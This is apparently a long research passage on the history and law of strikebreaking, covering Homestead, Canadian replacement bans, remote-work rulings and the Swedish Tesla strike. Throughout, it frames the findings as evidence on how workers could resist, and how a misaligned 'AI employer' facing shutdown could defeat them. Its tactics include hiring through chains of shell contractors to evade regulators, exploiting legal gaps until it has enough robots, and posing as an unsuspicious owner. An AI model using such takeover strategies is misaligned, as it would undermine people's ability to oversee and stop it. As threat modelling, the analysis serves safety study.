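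Rosenbloom (1998), in *Strikebreaking and the Labor Market in the United States, 1881-1894*, examined more than 2,000 strikes to find out where employers used replacements and where those workers came from. The use of replacements did not vary much by region or city size, but employers in smaller cities or outside the Northeast were more likely to bring people from elsewhere. This suggests that railroads and recruiters let firms with few workers nearby replace strikers, as a firm in New York could do by hiring locally. Employers did not use replacements more often in slumps, even though more people needed work. This may have been partly because workers chose their strikes more carefully in bad years.

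Whether a firm used replacements depended far more on its industry than on its location. Other things equal, mining firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to use them than firms in Rosenbloom's baseline industries, and construction firms were 12 points less likely. Printing and publishing firms were 18 points more likely. Bittarello repeated the analysis on nearly 16,000 lines of the tables and found differences in the same directions, but the mining result became too imprecise to rely on when the analysis gave more weight to strikes that hit many firms.

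The sociologist Howard Kimeldorf argued in *Worker Replacement Costs and Unionization* (2013) that unions first took hold where strikers were expensive to replace, because early strikes there had a chance of success and victories helped new unions survive. Skill raised the cost of replacement because few outsiders could do the work. Isolation also raised it, since an employer with a remote mine had to bring in and house every replacement. Replacement was also costly when work could not wait, because the employer took losses before newcomers could learn the job.

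There is fairly good evidence that isolation made strikers harder to replace. Isaac and colleagues found that employers in outlying mining regions used replacements much less often than the national average, and they too suggest that the cost of getting people there was the reason. The evidence that skill made strikers harder to replace is weaker. Rosenbloom found that strikers in skilled occupations were about as likely to face replacements as other strikers, and Bittarello found the same in a larger sample. But both had only crude measures of skill. Bittarello counted manufacturing workers as skilled if the agents had named their trade.

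Printing fits Kimeldorf's account poorly. Printers needed years to learn their trade and newspapers could not wait, yet printing firms used replacements unusually often. A newspaper cannot sell Monday's edition on Thursday, so a stoppage may have been costly enough to justify a search for printers at almost any price. If so, urgency helps the workers only when the employer cannot find replacements.

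Schmick (2018), in *Collective Action and the Origins of the American Labor Movement*, finds that unions and strikes were more likely in counties where an industry had many employers and a workforce of intermediate size. This suggests that where unions formed depended on how easily workers could organize, not only on how easily employers could replace them. Both explanations can apply to the same place, since a mining camp may have had enough miners to sustain a union and no replacements nearby.

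### Workers whom the unions had shut out

Some replacement workers had little reason to honor a picket line. Many American unions of the period refused to admit African Americans, and several railroad brotherhoods wrote the exclusion into their constitutions, so an African American worker who honored a railroad strike was protecting jobs that the strikers would not let him hold.

Whatley (1993), in *African-American Strikebreaking from the Civil War to the New Deal*, searched the historical literature and found 141 strikes between 1847 and 1929 in which employers used African American replacements. Only 12 took place south of Virginia. Of the strikes before 1910, 93 percent were in iron and steel, coal, meatpacking, railroads and dock work. All of these industries except meatpacking had large southern branches where African Americans had learned the work. Meatpackers hired mostly unskilled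 people, so they could use replacements with no experience. In both cases, employers could hire capable people who had no obligation to the union.

Strikebreaking offered African Americans more than money. Employers in the North kept them out of skilled jobs and foremen's posts, so a strike could open work that was closed to them at other times. Whatley also draws on local histories in which growing racial discrimination weakened class ties and strengthened racial ones, until some African American communities came to accept strikebreaking as a fair way to get a job. Strikers already despised these workers, so the threat of their contempt did little to deter them, and in Naylor's model of reputation they would have had almost nothing to gain by joining the strike.

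We can't tell from the number of incidents how common the practice was, because Whatley relied on published accounts, which miss many cases and focus on the violent ones. Sterling Spero and Abram Harris, writing in 1931, thought that white replacements had broken many more strikes than Black replacements had, and that strikers noticed Black workers more. One estimate, however, is that 30,000 to 40,000 African Americans worked as replacements in the national steel strike of 1919. Both could be right if African Americans were a small share of all replacements but a large share in a few big disputes.

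In this case the unions had themselves enlarged the pool of replacement workers by shutting some workers out. A worldwide refusal to work for an AI employer could repeat the mistake if its organizers came mostly from rich countries and asked poorer workers to give up good pay without offering them anything in return. Unlike workers shut out of a union, these poorer workers would share in the benefits of the refusal, but they would need to believe that before they joined.

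### What the police did

Whether replacements could enter a workplace safely depended partly on the police. Isaac and colleagues compared New York and Chicago, the two cities with the most strikes. Employers used replacements in 39 percent of strikes in New York and 40 percent in Chicago. Their use was associated with a fall of about 35 percentage points in a strike's chance of success in New York, compared with 21 points in Chicago.

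Merchants and manufacturers ran New York's government in these years. At the Steinway piano factory in 1872, police clubbed strikers and led replacements across the picket line, and they treated later strikes there similarly. New York policemen sometimes did the strikers' jobs themselves. In Chicago, Mayor Carter Harrison depended on working-class votes and controlled the police personally. He promoted officers who sympathized with labor and would resist using violence against strikers. During strikes by brickmakers, furnace workers and ore shovelers in 1882, police commanders let neighborhood crowds confront the replacements, and the strikers won.

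The explanation is plausible, but Chicago and New York can differ in many ways besides their police. Chicago's policing became harsher from 1885 and was much like New York's by the end of the period. This would have narrowed the measured difference between the cities, so the effect of tolerant policing may have been larger than 14 points. Comparing Chicago strikes before and after the change would be a stronger test, since the city and most of its industries stayed the same.

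Where the police stood aside, crowds often frightened replacements away. Strikes in this period therefore got some of their power from force or the threat of it. People who refuse to work for an AI employer could not intimidate anonymous contractors in this way.

### Homestead and Newark

Henry Clay Frick, who ran the Carnegie company, began preparing for the Homestead dispute before anyone had stopped work. He wanted lower pay rates and a mill without the Amalgamated Association of Iron and Steel Workers, whose contract expired at the end of June 1892. He put a high fence around the works, arranged for the Pinkerton detective agency to send 300 guards, and then shut the workers out. By the commissioner's definitions this was a lockout because the employer initiated it, though most historians call it a strike.

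Frick wanted the guards to secure the mill so that replacements could enter it. The guards came up the Monongahela River on barges before dawn on July 6, but the strikers' lookouts had seen them, and a crowd met them at the landing. At least ten people died in the fighting that day, and the guards surrendered. The workers and their neighbors now controlled every way into the mill, so Frick could not bring in a new workforce however much he offered to pay.

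The governor of Pennsylvania then sent in the state militia, and about 8,000 soldiers occupied the town from July 12. Under their protection, the company brought in replacements, housed many of them inside the fence and restarted the furnaces. Whatley lists African Americans among the replacements but could not establish how many. Prosecutors charged strike leaders with murder and later with treason. Juries acquitted those who came to trial, but the cases kept the leaders away from the strike and drained the union's money.

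The workers held out until November, when the union voted by a narrow margin to let its members return to work. The company hired the strikers it wanted and dealt with them individually. The large American steel mills then kept unions out, with few interruptions, until the 1930s.

The pool of replacement workers was probably much the same on July 13 as on July 7, but in between the state had opened the gate. An AI employer at war with the government could not expect soldiers to escort its workers. But one that owned a power plant through a lawful company, and had given nobody cause for suspicion, could, like any other owner, call the police about a blocked entrance.

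In 1881, the owners of a struck foundry in Newark, New Jersey, recruited 50 men in New York City. When the men arrived and learned that they were there to break a strike, they refused to work and demanded a day's pay for the journey. Isaac and colleagues cite the story, which the *Chicago Tribune* reported on July 1, 1881, as evidence that the rule against taking strikers' jobs could hold beyond the strikers' own town.

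The owners had apparently not mentioned the strike when they hired the men. Hiding it got 50 people to Newark, but at the foundry the men could find out for themselves what they had come to do. They then refused the work together, so the owners lost all 50 at once. Contractors working alone online would have no other recruits to talk to.

One newspaper story cannot establish how often this happened. In 1881–86, more than 37,000 people from other places took jobs at struck firms and kept them, and many must have known about the strike. But the bureau's agents counted only those still employed when a strike ended, so the totals leave out recruits who went home.

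## Modern studies of replacement workers and of laws against them

A century after the strikes that Wright's agents recorded, large American employers seldom hired replacements. Cramton and Tracy studied 3,129 contract negotiations in the 1980s, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Of these, 312 led to a strike, and employers hired replacements in 14 percent of those strikes, compared with about 40 percent in the 1880s. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that employers hired replacements in 17 percent of smaller strikes and 11 percent of large ones in 1985.

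Good records of replacements no longer existed, so Cramton and Tracy searched newspapers, magazines and trade journals for each strike and usually found more than two dozen articles. They asked the firms and unions to correct the results. Only 15 percent replied, but the replies confirmed the press reports. Press reports could also include replacements who left before the strike ended, whom the records of the 1880s missed.

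### Which strikers employers replaced

Employers were less likely to replace experienced workers. Where average work experience was 2.2 years longer, the chance that a strike brought replacements was 8 percentage points lower, a large difference given that the overall chance was 14 percent. Experienced workers usually know more about their particular plant, so newcomers take longer to match them. Records from the 1880s, which have only crude measures of skill, showed no such pattern. Cramton and Tracy had no information on the strikers themselves, so they used the average experience of union members in each industry. Their result may therefore partly reflect other differences between industries, and it depends on only about 44 strikes with replacements.

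Firms should find replacements more easily when many people nearby want work. The estimates fit this, but the effect is small. An unusually strong local job market lowered the chance of replacement by about 2 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The skills of the people looking for work may matter more than their number. Permanent replacement often followed layoffs under the previous contract, and those layoffs may have left experienced workers near the plant who needed a job.

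In August 1981, President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who were striking illegally. The law for private firms did not change, but afterward they were about 9 percentage points more likely to use replacements in a strike, other things equal. This comparison is rough because the sample contains few disputes from before the firings. Union leaders thought Reagan had shown private employers that replacing strikers was acceptable. Firms were also about 8 percentage points more likely to use replacements if another firm in the same industry and state had done so within the past year, which suggests that they copied one another. AI employers that shared information could copy a successful method much faster.

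Replacements restored only part of a firm's output. Firms with no replacements ran at 43 percent of capacity. Those with temporary replacements filled 41 percent of the strikers' jobs on average and ran at 67 percent of capacity, while those with permanent replacements filled 36 percent and ran at 56 percent. Cramton and Tracy also describe a smaller survey by the economist Cynthia Gramm. In 35 large strikes, firms ran at 90 percent of capacity with temporary replacements, 77 percent with permanent ones and 57 percent with none. But in 21 small strikes in New York, firms ran at around 60 percent whether or not they hired replacements. With so few cases, the averages could easily reflect differences between the firms that chose to hire and those that didn't.

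Strikes lasted 32 days on average without replacements, 70 days with temporary replacements and 217 days with permanent ones. Employers hired permanent replacements an average of 48 days after the old contract expired, by which time a typical strike without replacements was over. They were often responding to a strike that was already long, so the averages don't show that permanent replacements lengthen a strike by six months. In many of the longest "strikes," bargaining had effectively ended because the employer had a new workforce. American law gives such an employer a reason to wait, because strikers who have lost their jobs to permanent replacements can vote in union elections for only twelve months after the strike began. After that, the replacements can vote the union out without them.

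### Fewer strikes but more disputes

A union whose contract has expired can keep its members at work under the old terms instead of striking, and put pressure on the firm by, for example, having them work slowly or follow every rule to the letter. Economists call this a holdout. In 1986, the union federation AFL-CIO advised its leaders that staying on the job might be wiser when an employer was trying to force a strike.

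Unions appear to have held out instead of striking when they expected to be replaced. Cramton and Tracy estimated each union's risk of replacement, which ranged from almost zero to more than 50 percent. When the risk was 11 percentage points higher, the share of disputes that were strikes was 5 points lower, but disputes of all kinds were 14 points more common. A holdout costs both sides less than a strike, so a union that plans one has less reason to accept a poor offer immediately.

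These two effects nearly cancel out. In an early version of their study, Cramton and Tracy estimated that a ban on replacements would have raised the share of negotiations ending in a strike by 3 percentage points, or 30 percent. In the published 1998 article, they replaced this estimate with 1.4 points, or slightly over 10 percent, and warned that it was too imprecise to settle the size of the effect. By the same method, a ban would have lowered the share of negotiations leading to a dispute of any kind by 16 points.

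The holdout could also help people who object to an AI employer. Someone who stays in a job and does it slowly or badly leaves no vacancy for a replacement to fill, and the employer can't respond until it notices the problem. An AI that inspected every piece of work could notice quickly, but some bad work passes inspection and its effects appear only years later.

### The quality of replacement work

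Capacity figures measure how much a plant produces, not whether its products are safe. Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas (2004) examined quality in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations*, a study of the tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone. Workers at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, struck from July 1994 to May 1995, and the company hired permanent replacements. In August 2000, it recalled millions of tires after treads had separated on the road, often on Ford Explorers.

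Krueger and Mas compared tires made at Decatur during the dispute with tires made there before and after it, and with tires from the company's other plants. A design fault should have affected tires from every plant, and a problem with the Decatur building or its machines should have affected tires made there in every year. Instead, failure rates were significantly higher for tires made at Decatur during the dispute. Tires from that period also did worse in the company's laboratory tests. By a rough calculation, the extra defects led to more than 40 deaths.

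The monthly timing of the defects fits anger at the company, or hostility between returning strikers and replacements, better than it fits the replacements' inexperience. Defects were especially common in early 1994, before the strike, when the regular workforce was still there and the company was demanding lower wages. They were common again in late 1995 and early 1996, when many returning strikers worked beside the people who had replaced them. The worst tires did not come from the period when replacements worked mostly on their own. However, this evidence comes from one plant and one dispute, and Krueger and Mas could not observe who made which tire.

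An AI employer whose contractors had never heard of a dispute would avoid that kind of hostility. It would be in more danger if it won back some of the people who had refused and had them work alongside their replacements. It also might not learn of the damage for years, as with the recall, which came five years after the strike ended. A power transformer or a batch of chips with hidden faults could fail after the AI had come to depend on it.

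Hospital strikes provide more cases to study. In *Do Strikes Kill?* (2012), Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner compared patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004 with patients admitted to the same hospitals at other times. They used hospitals without strikes to account for general trends. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3 percent more likely to die in the hospital, so if 20 in 1,000 would normally have died, nearly 24 would die during a strike. Readmissions within 30 days rose by 5.7 percent. The patients were about as sick as usual and received about as much treatment, so the difference probably came from the quality of care.

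Hospitals that hired replacement nurses during strikes did no better than hospitals that hired none, even though the replacements were qualified and federal law requires unions to give hospitals ten days' notice. A nurse new to a ward does not know where the supplies are or which doctor to call at night. But the hospitals that expected the most trouble may have been the ones that hired replacements, in which case the replacements could have helped without making up for the harder situation.

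Nearly 15,000 nurses struck at several of New York City's largest private hospitals in January 2026, and the hospitals stayed open with temporary nurses until the strikers returned in February. The replacements succeeded in maintaining capacity, but Gruber and Kleiner's results show that patients can fare worse even when a hospital stays open. Some employers can tolerate worse work, however. A set of labeled images with one error in fifty may still be good enough to train an AI, whereas a single mistake by a power grid operator can cut off the whole system.

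### The American rule on permanent replacement

In the 1980s, the law allowed large American employers to replace strikers. Singh and Jain (2001), in *Striker Replacements in the United States, Canada, and Mexico*, trace the rule to *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, a 1938 Supreme Court case. When the union at the company's San Francisco office went on strike, the company brought in employees from other cities to keep the office running. After the strike failed, the company took back all the strikers except five of the most active union supporters. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, called this discrimination.

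The Supreme Court agreed with the board about the five men. But it also remarked that an employer may replace strikers to keep its business going and need not dismiss the replacements when the strikers ask to return. Although nobody had asked the Court to decide that question, the remark became the rule. A striker in the United States therefore cannot lawfully be fired for striking over pay, but may find the job filled when the strike ends.

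If an employer's violation of labor law caused a strike, the employer may hire only temporary replacements. Employers also may not treat replacements better than strikers who return. In *Belknap v. Hale* (1983), a company had promised replacements permanent jobs and then let them go so that strikers could return, and the Supreme Court allowed the replacements to sue. Promising permanent jobs helps an employer recruit but makes the dispute harder to settle, because the employer must break that promise to give strikers their jobs back.

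Attempts to change the rule have failed. A bill against permanent replacement passed the House of Representatives in 1991 but fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to reach a vote in the Senate. Courts struck down state laws in Maine and Minnesota. In 1995, President Bill Clinton barred the government from doing business with firms that used permanent replacements, and an appeals court overturned that order too.

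The Committee on Freedom of Association of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, rejects the American position. After a complaint by the AFL-CIO, it concluded in 1991 that workers do not really have a right to strike if they may permanently lose their jobs for using it. The committee also regards hiring people to break a strike as a serious violation of workers' rights, except in services so essential that a government could forbid strikes in them. It can make recommendations to a government but cannot force an employer to follow them.

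Boeing used the American rule in 2025. About 3,200 machinists who build military aircraft around St. Louis struck in early August, and in September the company announced that it would hire permanent replacements. The machinists still rejected another offer in October, then accepted a five-year contract in mid-November, with raises of 24 percent over its term and a $6,000 bonus. The threat evidently did not make them return at once, perhaps because few replacements would have known how to assemble a fighter jet. It may have led them to settle for less than they wanted, but going three months without wages would have had the same effect.

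### What Canadian bans did to strikes and wages

Several governments have banned the use of replacement workers. Mexico has banned temporary and permanent replacements since 1931. Provincial law covers most Canadian workers, and Quebec passed the first provincial ban in 1977. British Columbia and Ontario followed in 1993, though a new government in Ontario repealed its ban two years later. Federal law covers about a tenth of Canadian workers, in industries such as banking and transport. A 1998 amendment to that law barred replacements only when an employer used them to undermine a union. A full federal ban took effect in June 2025.

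Quebec and British Columbia both forbid an employer to use new hires, or people from its other sites, to do strikers' work, though managers may do it. British Columbia lets an employer use strikers who consent to come back early, while Quebec, according to Singh and Jain, forbids the employer to use any member of the striking group. Quebec's rule would help a refusal that had barely crossed the threshold for stopping work, because it would make private offers to win back individual refusers illegal.

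The bans made it possible to study what happens when employers cannot hire replacements. Peter Cramton, Morley Gunderson and Joseph Tracy examined more than 5,000 Canadian contracts from January 1967 to March 1993, comparing negotiations under different provincial laws. Cramton and Tracy's 1998 article gives the results of a draft from 1993:

| Outcome | Change associated with a ban |
|---|---|
| Share of negotiations that led to a strike | Up 16 percentage points, about double |
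| Length of strikes | Up 34 percent (40 percent for large strikes) |
| Real wages | Up 11 percent |

Twice as many strikes, each lasting a third longer, would mean about 2.7 times as much time on strike. Workers still seem to have gained overall. Over a three-year contract, an 11 percent higher wage is worth about four months' pay. If strikes had lasted 50 days before the ban, the expected time on strike would rise from 8 days per contract to about 21, costing each worker another 13 days' pay. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy also concluded, in the version they published in 1999, that the higher wages more than made up for the extra strikes.

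The increase in wages under bans is the best sign in modern data that the power to hire replacements reduces workers' leverage. The increase in the length of strikes is more surprising because, as Singh and Jain explain, supporters of bans argue that replacements prolong strikes by letting the employer keep producing. One possible explanation is that a ban strengthens the union's threat to strike, so the union asks for more and then needs longer to find out whether the firm can afford it.

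These estimates depend almost entirely on Quebec. The data end in March 1993, the year British Columbia and Ontario introduced their bans, so those provinces could have contributed at most three months of contracts under a ban. Although the study accounted for other labor laws, anything else that made Quebec's unions more combative after 1977 could have increased the measured effect.

The Canadian increase of 16 points is more than ten times the 1.4 points that Cramton and Tracy predicted for the United States, partly because they had no American ban to study and inferred its effect from differences in risk between unions. The Canadian laws also forbid more than new hires. Cramton and Tracy write that firms cannot use transferred workers or managers to keep production going, although Singh and Jain's reading of the statutes suggests that managers are still allowed. A law that bars only outside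 replacements would probably have a smaller effect.

All of this evidence concerns firms that obeyed the ban or expected to be caught. A misaligned AI facing shutdown would have little reason to obey, and its gain from replacements could be far larger than any fine.

### Orders against two employers in 2026

An early case under the new federal ban involved Canada's central bank. The bank's security officers in Ottawa and Montreal struck in June 2026 for better pay and stable schedules. The union counted 63 strikers, according to Morrison (2026), in *Bank of Canada ordered to stop using replacement workers during strike*. On July 7, the Canada Industrial Relations Board found that the bank had broken the law by using contract guards from Garda and the services of union members, and ordered it to stop.

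The bank then used guards from Pinkerton, the successor of the agency that Frick had hired for Homestead. Canadian HR Reporter's *Bank of Canada ordered to stop using replacement workers during strike* (2026) reported that the board ruled against the bank again later in July. The bank replied that it had obeyed the first order, that the board had not yet given its reasons for that order, and that it had a duty to protect the country's assets. It added that it was considering all its legal options. A comment in Canadian HR Reporter's *Bank of Canada reprimand highlights limits of new rules for replacement workers* (2026) said the board's refusal suggested "a relatively stringent test."

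The two orders came within a month of the start of the strike, which is fast for a legal process. But the employer, with a few dozen posts to fill, had found two sets of replacements in that time. The board could act because it knew who the employer was and where the guards worked. If an AI employer hired through a chain of small companies, investigators would have to identify it before they could issue an order, and it could change contractors again in the meantime.

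The second case was a strike at Highland Valley, a copper mine in British Columbia where Teck Resources employs about 1,200 members of the United Steelworkers. On October 21, 2026, the union gave 72 hours' notice of a strike, and the workers walked out that Saturday. The Canadian Press' *Union issues 72-hour strike notice for Teck copper mine in B.C* (2026) reports that the union wanted Teck to deal with staff shortages, among other things, and doubted that the company could attract and keep skilled tradespeople. If the union was right, Teck was already short of skilled tradespeople before it needed to replace those on strike.

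Less than four weeks later, the province's labor board found that Teck had used replacement workers despite the ban. Phan Nay (2026) reported in *Teck Used Illegal Replacement Workers, Labour Board Finds* that the union planned to keep fighting the practice after the ruling.

The unions also sought support outside the board. Earlier in November, the British Columbia Federation of Labour asked other unions to freeze the mine's products, a form of sympathy action. Phan Nay (2026), in *BCFED Calls for Unions to Freeze Highland Valley Copper Products*, called this an "exceptional step." A freeze can hurt an employer even when replacements keep the mine running, because copper is worth little to Teck until someone moves it. The same tactic would work against an AI employer that needed deliveries of chips or spare parts, but it would not stop computing work, whose results leave a data center through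 a cable.

### Replacements who never enter the workplace

Bans on replacement workers date from a time when a replacement had to cross a picket line. Quebec's courts have since heard a case in which a replacement did not cross one. On June 4, 2021, Groupe CRH Canada gave notice of a lockout to the union representing about 130 workers at its cement plant in Joliette, north of Montreal. One of the people who then took over their duties was a non-union operations analyst who was attached to the plant but had worked from home since March 2020.

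Quebec's Labour Code forbids employers from having their other employees do the work of striking or locked-out workers "in an establishment where a strike or lock-out has been declared." The case depended on whether the analyst's home was part of the establishment. The code doesn't define "establishment" outside the public sector, according to a note by the Gouvernement du Québec.

In 2021, Quebec's labor tribunal decided that a company's establishment extended virtually to wherever its staff used the technology it had given them to work from home. Four people, including an analyst, had broken the rules on replacement workers, according to CTV News' *Quebec court expands scope of what employer's establishment means*.

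The company asked the Superior Court to review the part of the ruling that concerned the analyst, and won in April 2023. *Can an employer use the services of an employee working from home*, an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, gives the court's reasons. An establishment was the physical place where the locked-out employees normally worked, and nobody had declared a lockout at the analyst's house. Investigators may also inspect an establishment for illegal replacements, so the tribunal's reading would have let them into people's homes. The court also thought that if the law needed updating, the legislature should do it.

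In November 2026, three judges of the Quebec Court of Appeal overturned that decision and restored the tribunal's ruling. *Les dispositions anti-scabs peuvent s'appliquer au télétravail, selon la Cour d'appel* (Lévesque, 2026) reports that employers and unions elsewhere had followed the case closely, and that the province's main employers' council and two labor organizations took part in the appeal. *Anti-scab rules can apply to remote workers* (Wilson, 2026) gives the union's account of the judgment. The judges found that working from home did not break the analyst's link with the plant, because she used the employer's tools and worked under its authority. They added that the ban is meant to keep strikes effective as well as to prevent violence on picket lines.

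That last point matters for remote work in general. If the purpose of a ban is to preserve the strikers' leverage, a remote replacement does the same harm as one in the building. The ban would not need to cover remote replacements if its only purpose were to prevent fights at the gate.

The judges held only that the tribunal could reasonably read the law as it did in these circumstances, not that every remote replacement is illegal. The analyst was also the plant's own employee, whereas an earlier case dealt with outsiders, and the employer won. During a dispute at the newspaper *Journal de Québec* in 2007 and 2008, people working for other companies did the work of its journalists and photographers. The labor tribunal of the time held that replacements could not do this work anywhere, even if the journalists had normally done it away from the office. The courts called that reading unreasonable,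 as Mondaq's *The Court of Appeal confirms the right of an employer to continue* explains. Joubert (2011) wrote in *La Cour d'appel confirme le droit de l'employeur de continuer ses activités* that employees of other firms could do strikers' work as long as they did it outside the physical establishment.

An online contractor abroad resembles the newspaper's outside help far more than the analyst at Joliette. The contractor has no link to the struck workplace, may use their own computer, and may work for an intermediary that does not know about the strike. If the 2011 ruling still holds for outside firms, a Quebec employer that wants to replace office staff would do better to buy the work from another company than to use its own teleworkers.

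British Columbia has gone further. When employees of the airline caterer Gate Gourmet struck at Vancouver's airport in August 2022, the company gave their work to its staff in Calgary, Edmonton and Toronto. Even catering could be moved this way, presumably because aircraft could load meals for the return flight before leaving those cities. The labor board ordered the company to stop using replacements outside the province. The province's Court of Appeal upheld that order in 2025, as Ito (2025) reported in *No catering around the Code*.

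In 2001, Singh and Jain described the two provinces the other way around, with Quebec forbidding employers to move struck work to other sites and British Columbia allowing it. How far a ban reaches can depend as much on later court rulings as on the original statute, and an employer may use a gap in the ban for years while the courts decide. The Joliette case took more than five years from the lockout to the appeal ruling, and the Superior Court's decision allowed the practice for more than three of them. That might be long enough for an AI that needed replacements only until it had enough robots.

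Gate Gourmet also had a business in Vancouver that the board could give orders to, and the replacements worked for the same company. A board in British Columbia has no such power over a contractor in Nairobi who takes an hour of work from an anonymous client. It could act against a company in the province that bought the results, if it could prove where they came from. Online labor platforms and payment companies would be easier to find than the client, but the Canadian bans apply to employers, and a platform can truthfully say that it employs neither the strikers nor their replacements.

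## Case histories of strikes against employers that hire across borders

Quebec has a statute against replacing strikers, but Swedish unions rely on custom. According to the unions, Swedish employers had not used strikebreakers since the 1930s. Tesla then began flying in mechanics from abroad during a strike that started on October 27, 2023. The strike lasted 1,027 days and ended in August 2026 without the agreement the union wanted. Tesla could draw on workshops across Europe, and 14 unions in four countries helped the strikers, so the dispute tests how widely an employer can recruit replacements and how widely other workers can refuse in response.

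### The dispute at Tesla's Swedish workshops

IF Metall, the Swedish metalworkers' union, had been trying for five years to get Tesla's local subsidiary to sign a collective agreement, the labor researcher German Bender wrote in *Tesla strike set to escalate further as more unions join*. A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer that sets pay and conditions for the workforce. Tesla said its terms were already as good or better. The union said that Tesla's wages were below the industry average and that the agreement would add guaranteed yearly raises, insurance and larger pensions.

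No Swedish law requires an employer to sign a collective agreement. Most do, because unions have wide powers to strike and both sides have respected the same norms since a national agreement in 1938. Social Europe's *Tesla outlasted the world's strongest union movement*, a later article by Bender, puts coverage at 98 percent of blue-collar workers in firms of Tesla's size, about 400 employees in Sweden.

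IF Metall called out about 120 mechanics at Tesla, but only some 40 seem to have walked out on the first day, and the number peaked at around 80. Roughly 40 percent of the union's members there never joined the strike. The union paid strikers 130 percent of their wages, to cover lost benefits as well as pay, and it could expel members who refused to strike. In Calvete and Griebeler's model, a strike can hold at almost any size when workers lose nothing by joining and are penalized for staying at work. The turnout at Tesla is a reason not to rely too heavily on that result.

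### Mechanics from fourteen countries

In May 2024, The Local's *Swedish union slams Tesla for bringing in foreign strike breakers* reported that Tesla had flown in 24 workers to one service center on 41 occasions since February, according to public documents from Sweden's workplace safety authority. This suggests short stays and repeat visits. The workers came from 14 countries, including Portugal, Ireland, Italy and Britain. A union official said some arrived by taxi with their suitcases, straight from Stockholm's main airport. He took this as proof that the strike was having an effect, and he was probably right that the center could not manage with the local staff who had stayed.

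According to Social Europe, Tesla relied on the European Union's Posted Workers Directive, which covers employees sent to work temporarily in another member state. The directive's text preserves the right to take collective action, but the directive still gave Tesla a lawful way to move people into workshops where employees were on strike.

Unlike the replacements at Homestead or in New York's hospitals, Tesla's replacements already worked for the company and knew its cars, tools and software, so Tesla mainly had to pay for their flights. Replacing all 80 strikers at the peak required an average of fewer than six people from each of the 14 countries.

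The strike also left only a small gap to fill. Sweden's mediation agency reported in February 2024 that more than 90 percent of Tesla's roughly 300 Swedish employees had stayed at work, according to *Full Timeline* (Alvarez, 2026), a chronology in the trade publication EVwire. By May 2026 the struck workshops were reportedly fully staffed, according to *IF Metall orders strikers back to work in new "yo-yo" tactic* (Alvarez, 2026).

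An AI employer that ran several sites with identical equipment could also move its own employees across borders to replace strikers. A technician who replaces servers in an Irish data center could do the same job in a Swedish one the next morning. Old power stations differ more from one another, so a crew flown in from abroad would need time to learn each one. The Tesla strike provides little evidence about the pay premium an AI employer would have to offer, because Tesla was moving its own employees rather than recruiting new workers.

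### Ports, mail and electricity

Swedish law allows sympathy action, which American and British law forbid. A negotiator for LO, IF Metall's confederation, said the unions were looking for whatever "makes it really hard for Tesla to breathe, eat, and live." They did not try to get as many people as possible to stop work.

IF Metall began on November 3 by stopping work on Teslas at independent workshops, where 470 workers could still repair other makes. Dockers at four ports stopped unloading Tesla's cars on November 7, and ten days later the blockade covered all of Sweden's 50 or so ports. Within four weeks of November 3, electricians had also stopped repairing 213 charging stations, cleaners were staying away from four sites, postal workers had stopped Tesla's mail, and painters were refusing body work at 109 repair shops. In December, the Danish transport union 3F announced that it would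 block Tesla's cars in Danish ports, and unions in Norway and Finland did the same, according to IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions.

| Action | Immediate effect | How Tesla got around it | Cost that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port blockade | No shipments by car carrier | Lorries and passenger ferries | Probably dearer transport |
| Mail blockade | No license plates | Buyers ordered plates to their homes | Legal costs of about $910,000 |
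| Refusal to connect chargers | New stations had no power | Batteries at some stations | More than 250 charging stalls idle |
| Refusal to make parts | A Swedish factory stopped supplying Tesla | Another supplier | Finding and switching to the new supplier |

At first, the port blockade seemed to stop Teslas from arriving by sea, but cars could still enter Sweden by road. A union spokesperson quoted by Portside said that Swedish ports had often received one to three shipments of Teslas a week and that none had arrived since the strike began. Alvarez reports that new Tesla registrations rose from about 5,500 in the last quarter of 2023 to about 5,800 in the next, when dockers in all four countries were refusing to handle the cars.

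In the mail blockade, postal workers refused to deliver the license plates that the Swedish Transport Agency sends to Tesla for its new cars. In December 2023, a court declined to lift the blockade while it considered the case. Fortune (2023) said this effectively paused deliveries to customers in Tesla's fifth-biggest European market. Early in 2024, Tesla told buyers to order the plates themselves, as the registered owners, and postal workers delivered them to the buyers' homes. To stop this, the union would have had to refuse mail to thousands of households.

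Tesla kept suing over the license plates even though it no longer needed to win. It lost against the postal company in two courts. In June 2026, an administrative appeal court also ruled against it, with one judge dissenting. Engstrand (2026) reported in *Oenig kammarrätt ger myndighet rätt mot Tesla* that the court found the Transport Agency had done its duty once it handed the plates to the postal company. Court rulings in strikers' favor are evidently of limited use to them when the employer has another way around the strike.

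Tesla's most lasting trouble was getting electricity to its charging stations. Only the local grid company can connect a station, and its electricians refused. When Tesla tried to force a connection in Ljungby, a court accepted the strike as a valid reason for the delay, according to Teslarati. Tesla ran some stations on large batteries, but by August 2026 more than 250 stalls at 20 sites had no power, although some had been finished since 2023. Alvarez (2026) noted in *Tesla will connect 250 blocked Supercharger stalls in Sweden* that connecting them would enlarge Tesla's Swedish network by more than 20 percent.

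Even so, the electricians mainly prevented growth, and most of the stations already on the grid evidently kept running. A similar refusal against an AI employer might leave its existing data centers running but keep it from opening new ones. That could still be valuable if the AI needed years of expansion before it could do without people.

The strike against Tesla also affected drivers and workers at other companies. During the winter holidays of 2025, queues of 50 to 150 electric cars of every make formed at charging stations near ski resorts, where new Tesla stalls had no power. Workers at Hydro Extrusions, an aluminum factory in the town of Vetlanda, refused to make parts for Tesla. The factory lost the contract, and 20 of them lost their jobs. People asked to support a refusal elsewhere would have reason to consider whether they could lose their jobs too.

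The fall in Tesla's Swedish sales, from 21,894 registrations in 2024 to 7,252 in 2025, is hard to attribute to the strike. The blockades were in force throughout 2024, when Tesla's Model Y was the country's best-selling car, and still in force in the spring of 2026, when sales recovered. Alvarez also points to a model change that interrupted deliveries for months and to public anger at Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. The strike may have contributed to that anger, but nobody has isolated its effect.

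After the defeat, IF Metall's chief negotiator, Simon Petersson, told the labor newspaper Dagens Arbete that none of the union's measures had directly threatened Tesla's operations (*Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken*, 2026).

### How Tesla ended the strike

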